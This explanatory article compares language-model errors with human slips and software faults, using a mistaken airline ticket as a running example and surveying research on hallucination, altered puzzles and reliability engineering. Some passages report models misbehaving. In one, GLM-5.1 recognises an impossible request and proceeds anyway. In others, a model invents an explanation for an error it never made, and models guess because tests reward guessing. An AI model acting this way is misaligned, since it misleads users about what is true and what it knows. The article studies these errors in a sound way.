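# Analogies between machine learning errors and human or software errors

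## What counts as an error in a person, a program and a model

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. It is used to make spam filters, image classifiers and language models, which are the neural networks behind chatbots and AI assistants. Developers train language models on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. All of these systems make errors, and people describe those errors in words borrowed from human mistakes and software faults. When a chatbot gives a false date, people may say that it "misremembered", that it has a "bug", or that it "hallucinated", the usual term for presenting a fluent false statement as fact. The choice of word affects what people expect to happen next. Someone who thinks of the error as a bug expects a programmer to find it and remove it permanently, which nobody expects with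 a colleague's bad memory.

A user asks an AI assistant, a language model connected to an airline's booking system, for a seat on 3 May, but the ticket arrives for 5 March. The day and month were probably swapped somewhere between the request and the ticket, since 03/05 means 3 May in London and 5 March in New York. It is harder to say what kind of error this was.

### Whose standard?

Calling something an error means measuring it against a standard. James Reason, a British psychologist whose work on accidents has greatly influenced aviation and medicine, found dictionaries little help because they define "error", "mistake" and "fault" in terms of one another. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of one of Reason's books, quotes his working definition, under which an error is a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance.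 A pedestrian struck down by space debris has not erred, though he never gets across the street. Success can also be due to chance, so a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree and onto the green has not played well. For a person, then, the standard is that person's own plan and its goal.

A program has no plan of its own, so engineers judge it against a specification, a description of what it should do. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) considered this not quite enough, because a specification can misdescribe what the system is for. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, they define a failure as a departure from that purpose. A program can therefore meet its specification and still fail its users, who may find out only from the consequences. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

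A language model can be judged by two standards, and it can do well by one and badly by the other. One is the training objective, which scores how well the model's probabilities fit the training text. The other is the user's purpose, usually a true answer or a finished task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that does well on the training objective will state some falsehoods even if its training text contained none. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would state no falsehoods but would score very badly on the objective. The paper's argument uses the model to classify statements as valid or invalid. The model's rate of false output is at least twice its rate of misclassification, minus two corrections that are small in cases like birthdays, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so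 the model can learn little about one that appears only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, we should expect false answers on at least a fifth of birthday facts after the first stage of training. Later stages could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, so guessing always has a higher expected score than leaving a blank.

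The wrong ticket fails the user's purpose, but it may be correct under the booking system's specification. If the specification puts the month first and the system received 03/05, it should book 5 March. 03/05 may also be a very good continuation of "3 May" under the training objective, if most of the training text wrote the date that way.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts human errors by intention, first asking whether the person meant to act at all. If not, the event was an involuntary movement and not an error. If the person meant to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error was a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve the goal, the plan was inadequate, and Reason calls this a mistake.

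His examples come from medicine. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, an action that departs from a sound intention. A nurse who forgets a dose and gives it late has had a lapse, a failure of memory. Mistakes are rule-based or knowledge-based, depending on whether the person had a ready-made rule for the situation. A physician who knows that a patient with kidney problems needs an adjusted dose of a certain antibiotic, but uses the wrong formula to adjust it, makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because he doesn't know that kidney disease requires it makes a knowledge-based mistake. Both patients could end up with the same wrong dose, so an investigator could not tell from the dose alone which error had occurred.

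People make rule-based mistakes in three ways. They may apply a good rule in the wrong situation, as when a family doctor in the middle of a flu epidemic assumes a feverish child has flu and misses the meningitis. They may follow a bad rule, like the technician rewiring a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster, who habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Or they may fail to apply a good rule. Knowledge-based mistakes happen in new situations, where people have no rule that applies and must work out an answer as they go.

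Slips are a by-product of skill. They happen in familiar places, during tasks that people can do without thinking, when something else has their attention. Reason became interested in slips after a howling cat interrupted him while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. About 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are what he calls strong habit intrusions, in which a well-practised routine replaces the intended one. One such slip killed six people in Wales in 1982, when a bus driver took a double-decker along a route that he normally drove in a single-decker and tried to pass under a low railway bridge.

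In these terms, the wrong ticket is a habit intrusion. A human travel agent from Leeds might make the same error when filling in an American form. She knows that the customer wants 3 May, but she types the day first because she has done so for twenty years.

She has a fair chance of catching the slip. Reason thought slips much easier to detect than mistakes, because someone who has slipped need only compare the result with what she meant, whereas it is often unclear what the right plan would have been. Telling her to be careful would do little to prevent the next slip. In *Human error* (*British Medical Journal*, 2000), Reason argued for changing the conditions under which people work, because the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. Here, that would mean using a form that spells the month out.

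### Faults, internal errors and failures

Engineers use "error" more narrowly than psychologists do. Avižienis and colleagues place it between a fault and a failure. A fault, or bug in everyday speech, is the known or presumed cause of something going wrong. An error, more clearly called an "internal error", is a part of the system's state, such as a wrong value in memory, that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when an error causes the service that users receive to depart from correct service. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Many internal errors never cause failures, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it again.

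In an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell trace the chain from fault to failure back to people. A programmer errs and writes a wrong instruction, which is a dormant fault in the software. When an input reaches it, the instruction produces an internal error, and if that error reaches the output, there is a failure. The problem can also start earlier, when someone leaves a function out of the specification and programmers build the system without it. One could keep asking why the programmer erred, and then what caused that. Fault, they write, is a concept that "serves to stop recursion", and where the questions stop depends on who is asking, so a repair shop and a semiconductor physicist will settle for different causes.

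Now suppose that the wrong ticket came from a fault. A programmer wrote a routine that swaps day and month when it passes dates from the assistant to the airline. A request for 3 March leaves the fault dormant, since 03/03 is the same either way round. A request for 3 May activates it, and the memory holds 5 March. If the customer closes the page at that point, the wrong value disappears and no failure occurs. Otherwise, the failure occurs when the airline issues the wrong ticket.

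According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large and complex software are elusive. They depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and engineers can find them very hard to reproduce. The everyday picture of a bug as something that happens every time fits what the same paper calls solid faults, which anyone can trigger again at will. Software can also fail without warning. A failure is signalled if a mechanism in the system checks the service, detects the loss and issues a warning, and is otherwise unsignalled. The repair procedure sets software apart. Engineers diagnose the fault, correct it, and then verify the program again, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

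### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is also a program, and its essential code is short. *microgpt* (Andrej Karpathy, 2026) trains and runs a small GPT-type model in 200 lines of Python, with no outside libraries. Karpathy wrote that everything else is "just efficiency". The code contains almost none of what the finished model can do, because training puts that into the weights.

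Training begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each position in the text, the network uses the preceding tokens and its weights, which are adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for a probability of 0.99. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After many such steps, the weights reflect whatever regularities in the text helped to lower it. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions.

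To produce an answer, the trained model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the user's text, and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. The tutorial *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* shows five draws after the words "not all heroes wear": capes, hats, capes, capes, pants.

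A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, then the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a low temperature the most likely token takes nearly all the probability, and at a high one the other tokens become more likely. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* gives token probabilities for the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Australia. After OpenAI's GPT-4o produced "1,", the next token was "611" with a probability of 99.3 per cent and "622" with 0.7 per cent, or odds of about 142 to 1. Leaving other tokens aside, doubling the temperature would take the square root of the odds, so "622" would come up about 8 times in 100. Halving the temperature would square the odds, so "622" would come up about once in 20,000 draws.

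No line of the code that trains or runs the model states the height of a mountain, so a programmer who searched it for 622 would not find the figure. The code sets out how to multiply scores, adjust weights and draw a token, and it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The height is spread over the weights, along with everything else the model can produce. The faulty date routine, by contrast, has a line that takes the first number as the month, and anyone who can read the programming language can point to it.

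On this account the wrong ticket is a faulty generalisation from data. The training text came from both sides of the Atlantic and contained both day-first and month-first dates. Given a request for 3 May and an empty date field, the weights might assign a probability of 60 per cent to starting with "03" and 40 per cent to starting with "05", although this form puts the month first. The program draws "03" and completes the date as "03/05", which the form reads as 5 March. Every line of the program ran as its programmer intended, but the day-first order that held in much of the training text did not hold for this form.

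### When a likeness supports a prediction

All three descriptions fit the ticket, but the choice between them matters because it affects what people infer next. If they think the error was like a slip, they may infer that the assistant will probably get it right next time. If they think it was like a bug, they may infer that somebody can fix it. These are arguments from analogy, which use known likenesses between two things to infer a further one.

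The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1966 account of arguments by analogy, along with terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of features that two things are known to share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of remaining features of the familiar thing, which may or may not have a counterpart in the other. These remaining features are the ones that can lead to new predictions.

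An analogy can't be judged just by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences, as an deliberately absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments are too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock. Hesse therefore required a causal connection, within the familiar case, between the shared features and the inferred one. She also required that no known difference remove the essential part of that connection. According to the encyclopedia, requiring a cause is on the right track but probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and correctly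 predicted, without a causal theory, that metal points would attract lightning too. The shared and inferred features must be connected in some way, but a dependable correlation is sometimes enough.

A travel agent and a language model can both produce a plausible, neatly typed, wrong date. The agent will quite likely notice the error when she rereads the confirmation, because she remembers what she meant and has a moment to compare, not because the date is neatly typed. Anyone who extends this prediction to the model must show that something in it serves the same function as her memory and her chance to compare. A language model also runs on a computer, just as the date routine does, but a repair to the routine is final because a single line produced the failure. An error in the model may have no such line, even though both are software.

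### The wrong ticket, described three ways

The three descriptions lead to different predictions about whether the error will recur, who or what else will make it, whether there will be warning, and how to fix it.

| | A slip | A fault in a program | A faulty generalisation from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Now and then, when habit is strong and attention is elsewhere | Whenever the same date goes through the same routine, if the fault is solid | In some share of attempts; the share moves with the wording and the form |
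| Spread | Other people with the same habit, each at their own unlucky moment | Every copy of the program and every product that contains the routine | Other models whose training text was similar |
| Warning signs | The date clashes with an intention that the agent still remembers | None for a date that exists; perhaps an error message for one that does not | Perhaps a close split in the probabilities; none in the wording |
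| Repair | A form that spells out the month | Correct the line and verify again | Clearer instructions or further training, then a fresh measurement of the error rate |

Some of these predictions can be tested in an afternoon. If a solid fault swaps day and month, it will turn 132 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year into other valid dates without raising an error. Another 12, such as 3 March, will stay the same because the day and month numbers match. The remaining 221 have a day above 12, so a program that checks its dates will reject the swapped versions. A tester who tried a few dozen dates would see the pattern. Neither a slip nor a faulty generalisation gives any reason to expect all 132 dates to go wrong on every attempt.

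Other results would leave the matter open. An elusive fault can be as intermittent as a slip. A language model at a very low temperature may repeat its wrong date as regularly as a broken routine, so getting 5 March fifty times in a row would not show that a programmer had a line to correct. It helps to vary the request as well as repeat it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do both when they test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools. They run each task several times, reword the instructions and alter details that should make no difference, such as the format of dates. Rewording is the more informative test for the wrong ticket, because a faulty routine between the assistant and the airline receives only the date, however the customer phrased the request, and will swap the day and month every time. If "the third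 of May" produces the right ticket and "3 May" does not, the routine is probably not at fault.

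## The view that model errors are like human errors

People who liken model errors to human errors argue that people and models both go wrong in a few recurrent ways, often by giving a response that is usually right. The travel agent from Leeds, for example, could have got the American form wrong in hundreds of ways, but by far the most likely was to type the day before the month. If models and people do share this tendency, what psychologists know about people should help to predict what models will do.

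### The forms that human errors take

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason calls it a myth that errors are random. His evidence includes British studies of trains that passed red signals. A few signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases, so hard-to-see signals were probably a bigger cause than careless drivers.

Some human errors are easy to cause on purpose. Someone might be asked which tree an acorn comes from, what noise a frog makes, what a funny story is called, what another name for a cape is, and what rises from a bonfire. The answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke. If the next question is what the white of an egg is called, most people will say "the yolk". This is priming, in which earlier sounds or actions make a similar response more likely. The egg question also makes the error more likely because one right answer, "the white", is already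 in the question, and the other, "albumen", is a word that people seldom use.

Perseveration, in which people inappropriately repeat something from earlier, is closely related. Reason also describes a man who had just put down the telephone when visitors came in. He walked towards them with his hand outstretched and said "Smith speaking".

Strong habit intrusions, the kind of slip behind the Welsh bus crash, are most likely when a routine needs changing or when a new place resembles a familiar one. For example, someone leaving a library pulled out a wallet at the turnstile despite knowing there was nothing to pay. According to Reason, nearly all these errors occur because the mind falls back on a response that is "frequent, familiar and appropriate for the context" when inattention, forgetting or missing knowledge leaves the right one under-specified. This is a sensible way to guess, but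 it fails when the present case differs from the usual one.

### Familiar answers to altered puzzles

Researchers can look for habit intrusions in language models by changing a word or two of a well-known puzzle so that the famous answer becomes wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did this with 97 puzzles, making each one trivially easy. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, though proving this takes some mathematics. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and turn maroon.

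All ten models did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6 to 74.2 per cent and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4 to 17.5 per cent. On 22 of the easy puzzles, OpenAI's o1 got the answer wrong by repeating the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. The familiar wording explains at least part of the drop, because every model the team tried did better on 64 puzzles that kept the easy logic but changed the setting, for instance by turning chameleons into football fans. The team tested no people and took it as obvious that people would find the easy versions easy.

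Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same weakness using 149 variants of 25 puzzles; o3 solved 59.7 per cent of the variants. They say that people do better, but their main text gives no human scores.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on the same items in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models answered 30 such pairs ten times each, and 100 adults answered six items each.

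| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% right | 50.7% right |
| People | 50.5% right | 80.5% right |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there was none. People tended to make the opposite error, taking genuine riddles literally.

This evidence against the view that models err as people do is weaker than it looks, because a habit can only cause errors in someone who has it. The team discarded trials on which participants already knew the riddle, and found just 8 in 600, so almost all the participants were new to the riddles. Some models, however, could continue up to 43 per cent of the riddles nearly word for word when given the first 40 per cent of each. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version, as one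 would expect of a habit intrusion. A fairer comparison would be with people who have been telling the cowboy riddle for years, but none of these studies tested them.

People do make this kind of error with material they know well. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that the name should be Noah. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested people and models on questions of this type, and an early OpenAI model, GPT-3-davinci-003, was misled 72 per cent of the time.

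A single familiar detail may be enough to trigger the wrong routine. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six preferred walking, which would leave the car at home. As the distance varied, their preference for walking rose and fell much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. Hiding the distance moved all seven towards driving. The distance seems to have triggered the wrong routine in the models, much as the turnstile did in the library visitor.

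### Plausible conclusions

People's beliefs also affect how they judge logic. The argument "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided that there are any canines, but its conclusion is false. People are more likely to reject such an argument than one with the same form and a believable conclusion. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and their colleagues tested people and models on three kinds of reasoning problem. Both were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the logical answer.

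Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in more detail, using 1,280 arguments of this form. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument that had a plausible conclusion, but only 60.9 per cent of those with an implausible one. It correctly judged 98.0 per cent of invalid arguments with an implausible conclusion, but only 67.5 per cent of those with a plausible one. The content effect is the average of these two gaps (39.1 and 30.5 points), which is 34.8 points. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the effect shrank to 9.6 points. For a newer model, Qwen3-14B, step-by-step reasoning reduced it from 21.3 points to 1.4. No people judged these arguments, so the study doesn't show whether people would get the same ones wrong.

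Model errors may be becoming less like human errors. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beat the human control group on the Wason selection task in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. In this logic puzzle, people tend to look for evidence that confirms a rule and neglect evidence that could refute it. However, the task is a well-known textbook problem, so some of the models' success could come from memory, which also helps them with genuine riddles.

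### Errors that follow errors

Long tasks go wrong more often than short ones even if every step is equally reliable. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n steps is free of error with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of an error-free run falls to one half after about 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether earlier errors also make the next step less reliable.

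Their task needed almost no thought. The model received a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B almost never erred on the first turn, but within 15 turns the chance that it had made no errors had dropped below one half. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as they planted more errors, even in very large models. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. The Qwen3 versions kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

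Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually improve with practice, but they didn't test any people. Other researchers have found that people do get worse just after an error. In *The Sustained Influence of an Error on Future Decision-Making*, participants were right on 92.6 per cent of trials after a correct response and 85.8 per cent after an error. Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, found that the drop persists even when people have ample time to respond, and that when they err again, they tend to repeat the previous mistake. Van der Borght, Desmet and Notebaert (2016), in *Strategy Changes After Errors Improve Performance*, gave participants mental arithmetic, the human task most like the running total. Those who switched strategy after an error did better on the next problem, and those who kept the same strategy did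 worse.

Both people and models are prone to err again after a mistake, but the resemblance is limited. The human dip in the first of these studies was largely over by the second trial, while a model's wrong total stays in the text and can affect every later answer. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the training objective is the cause, since the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. That would also explain why removing the earlier turns helped, a remedy that has no human equivalent.

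The practical importance of this is less clear. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence comes from doctored records in tasks with no outside environment. An agent that has deleted a file must deal with the missing file as well as the record of deleting it. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), GPT-5 solved 90.9 per cent of mathematics problems when it used a code tool without errors and 61.5 per cent when errors occurred, but harder problems could have caused both the errors and the failures.

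Agents can also seem to learn from experience. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 56.8 per cent of the later errors, and from 76.0 per cent when the later error was of the same type. By contrast, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents built on small models repeating a tool call that has just failed, which closely resembles perseveration in people.

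### Whether the cause is shared

The usual explanation for these likenesses is that people and models both learn from experience and favour what was frequent in it. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test built from Dutch word puzzles, offers some direct support. Common answers were easier for both models and people, and the association between frequency and accuracy was 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. Even Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who oppose the comparison in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security), note that models tend to guess familiar place names such as "America" when the question is about somewhere more exotic. They suggest that this could be a version of the availability heuristic, the human tendency to go with whatever comes to mind first.

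If people and models make an error for the same reason, whatever causes or prevents it in people should do the same in models. The riddles show that this holds for familiarity. Attention is a harder case. In people, habits intrude when attention lapses. A model has no worries to distract it, but working through a problem in writing might serve as an attentional check, and it did reduce the content effect and prevent the knock-on errors in the running total. Written reasoning can also introduce errors. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a variant of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model that answered directly said that the population would stay the same. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only "temporarily infertile", and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

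The analogy with human error is weakest when the model notices the problem. The Welsh driver would presumably have braked if he had remembered that he was in a double-decker. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models requests with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, along with plenty of numbers to calculate with. On 44 per cent of the items, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Reason's category of slips does not cover this behaviour, which looks more like an employee knowingly following silly instructions, although even that comparison assumes a motive.

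There is some evidence about content effects from inside the models. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that "valid" and "plausible" correspond to similar directions in a model's internal activity. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64, compared with 0.13 or less for two control concepts. Adding the "plausible" direction to the model's activity could change its verdict on whether an argument was valid. The researchers guess that the overlap comes from the training text, where valid arguments mostly have true premises, so a model rarely needs to distinguish the two. The leading explanation of the human effect is instead that a fast, intuitive process supplies an answer before slower reasoning can correct it. Both explanations could be true, and human intuition may well come partly from the same regularity in what people read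 and hear. But nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes both effects.

The shared cause is therefore real but rather general. It is a good guide to which questions models will get wrong, namely those that differ slightly from very common ones, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the models will do next.

### Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit

The names for a model's false statements imply causes. "Hallucination" suggests a fault in perception, because a person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, but a chatbot that invents a birthday has only text to work from and perceives nothing. Researchers also use the word loosely. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), it also covers plausible content that nobody can verify, so a "hallucination" need not be an error.

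"Confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders, where patients fill gaps with invented memories and believe them. Oliveira and colleagues use it for cases in which a model supplies plausible details or explanations to fill a gap in its information. In an example from *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), experimenters secretly replaced the word "the" in a model's own answers and let it continue writing. Qwen2.5-72B had just told someone that there are seven days in a week when it found the word "rowboat" in its answer. It explained that it had meant to say "That's all!" and added "My mistake!" The model had invented an explanation for a mistake it hadn't made, and the explanation fitted the text much as a confabulating patient's story fits the circumstances. The term still implies a memory that normally works and has failed in this instance, whereas a language model produces true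 and false statements by the same process.

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They take their preferred term from Harry Frankfurt, who held that liars care about the truth because they want to hide it, while bullshitters don't care either way. On their view, a chatbot aims to produce convincing text, so it is indifferent to truth even when it is right. Their term doesn't imply that a model perceives or remembers, but it is debatable whether a model can lack concern for truth in the way that a careless speaker does. A model could also be indifferent to truth and still have information about it. Bertolazzi and colleagues found such information in one model, whose judgements of true and false they could switch by changing a single direction in its activity.

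The choice of term matters most when deciding how to fix the errors. "Hallucination" suggests giving the model better input, and "confabulation" suggests supplying the missing knowledge or teaching the model to admit the gap. "Bullshit" suggests changing what training and tests reward, and Kalai and colleagues also put much of the blame for guessing on those rewards.

### Performance and competence

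Even if a model made exactly the same errors as people, the causes might differ. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied an old distinction from linguistics and psychology between performance and competence. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is the underlying knowledge or ability. A tired mathematician and a child might give the same wrong answer to a sum for different reasons. Likewise, a model and a person who both say "yolk" need not have the same understanding of eggs.

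The distinction also guards against underrating models, because failing at a task does not prove that the ability is missing. Psychologists already accept this for people. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't detect false assumptions. Wu and colleagues found that models that had gone along with an impossible request could often supply the common sense they had failed to apply when asked only about the underlying fact, without the numbers and the planning task. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that models do learn ways of reasoning that are independent of content, but that these are entangled with knowledge about the world.

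Several philosophers argue that comparisons with people often hide models' competence. Cameron Buckner complains that critics hold machines to an idealised standard of human thought that people don't meet. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf add that a model may fail because of an incidental feature of the test, much as a clever student may fail an exam written in bad handwriting. The riddle experiment is open to both complaints. People had no time limit and could write on paper, while the models had their thinking modes off and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. People also got only half of the genuine riddles right, which would have looked like a serious failure in a model.

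These replies have limits. Malek and colleagues did allow o3 to think, and its score still fell 13 points when the puzzles became easier. Wu and colleagues chose their items partly because a model had failed them, so the best score, 54.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, is weak evidence of how often such errors happen in everyday use. Hidden competence helps someone who relies on a model mainly by making the error easier to fix. Wu and colleagues greatly reduced the failures by changing the prompt, with no further training, which would have been unlikely to work if the models had not known that slotted spoons leak.

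## The view that model errors are software faults

Programmers would call Wu and colleagues' change of prompt a workaround, a way to avoid a fault that nobody has corrected yet. Many of them think of every model error as a software fault, because a language model is a program, something in the program or its data causes its errors, and engineers have decades of practice with faulty programs.

### A model as instructions and data

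Software is usually defined as the instructions and data that determine how a computer turns an input into an output. In a language model, the weights are the data, and the instructions use multiplication and addition to combine them with numbers that represent the user's text. Some writers object that a model, like a video call, runs on software but is a different kind of thing. Defenders of the software view reply that every step between the question and the answer is a calculation that some line of code carries out.

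The random draws used to generate text also come from software, a pseudorandom number generator that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. With the same seed, input and weights, the model should produce the same text again, although small differences in how computers round numbers can change the result in practice. An engineer can also stop the calculation halfway, change a number and see what happens, which is difficult to do with a person.

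Ordinary software, like a model, contains data that nobody reads in full, such as the huge image files in a video game. Its programmers don't always know what it will output either, as with a weather forecasting package. The distinction between code and data also isn't sharp. A programmer could type every weight into the source code as a constant, and the model would then be all code and behave exactly as before.

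The chess program Stockfish shows how hard it is to draw a line between software and learned models. For years it evaluated positions with formulas that people had written. Its developers added a neural network in 2020 and removed the formulas in 2023. Stockfish played good chess throughout, and hardly anyone would say it stopped being software in 2023.

These arguments make a good case that a model is software, but that alone doesn't show that treating its errors as software faults is useful. Software is also hardware, in the sense that every instruction is a pattern of voltages in a chip, but people don't fix spreadsheet errors by repairing the chip. The better argument for the software view is that it directs people's attention to problems they may be able to fix and to methods that have worked before, because they already know that software can break and that others can misuse it.

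### Methods that carry over

Engineers who build aircraft and cars assume that every part will sometimes fail. They measure how often, then arrange the parts so that the whole fails less often. For example, Tesla's Cybertruck, which steers electronically, has two front steering motors with separate controllers. If each failed on one drive in 10,000, independently of the other, both would fail together on one drive in 100 million. Engineers can combine models in the same way, but multiplying their error rates is valid only if the models err independently, which they often don't.

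Measuring a low failure rate takes many trials. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Completing 300 runs without a failure is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, but showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which nobody could verify through test flights alone. Test results also apply to real use only if the model stays the same and the real inputs resemble the test inputs.

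After changing a program, engineers rerun their old tests, called regression tests, to check that what used to work still does. If a developer retrains the airline's assistant to write dates correctly, regression tests might show that it now gets currencies wrong. The developer can fix the random seed to make each result repeatable, but this checks only one of the many answers the model might give. Running each test many times and comparing the pass rates before and after retraining is more informative, though a drop from 97 passes in 100 to 95 could easily be due to chance.

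Engineers also test systems by making parts of them fail on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues made agents' tools time out or return errors, then divided each agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy. An agent that normally completes 80 per cent of its tasks, but only 60 per cent when its tools fail, would score 0.75. Using this and 11 other measures on 15 models, they found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, which the usual measure, average accuracy, would not have shown.

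### A wrapper that refuses doubtful answers

Safety engineers often give a system a safe state to fall back on when it is uncertain. For a model, this usually means adding a wrapper, an ordinary program that checks the model's output before it has any effect.

Suppose that the airline's assistant handles 1,000 bookings a day and gets 50 dates wrong. The wrapper looks up the probability that the model gave to the date it chose. If that probability is below a threshold, the wrapper refuses the booking and passes it to a human agent. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

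| Threshold | Bookings refused | Correct bookings refused | Wrong dates let through | Error rate among accepted bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 0.90 | 190 | 148 | 8 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 448 | 400 | 2 | 0.4% |

Stopping the first errors means refusing relatively few correct bookings. A threshold of 0.70 refuses one correct booking for every error it stops. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 stops six more errors but refuses another 252 correct bookings, or 42 for each error.

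The best threshold depends on how much each kind of failure costs. If a wrong ticket costs the airline £200 and a refused booking costs £5 of an agent's time, the daily cost is £10,000 with no wrapper, £4,300 at 0.70, £2,550 at 0.90 and £2,640 at 0.99. The airline should choose 0.90, which is slightly cheaper than 0.99. If a wrong ticket cost £1,000, 0.99 would cost less than half as much as 0.90.

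These results depend on the probabilities being informative. If they were unrelated to whether the date was right, refusing 190 bookings would stop about 10 errors instead of 42. The results also depend on human agents getting all the refused bookings right, which the agent from Leeds might not. Refusing can also be unsafe. For example, a driverless car can brake when its predictions are uncertain, but stopping on a motorway is hazardous too.

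### The school bus recall

The US government treats some errors by AI systems as product defects. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and must stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past a stopped school bus. That December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

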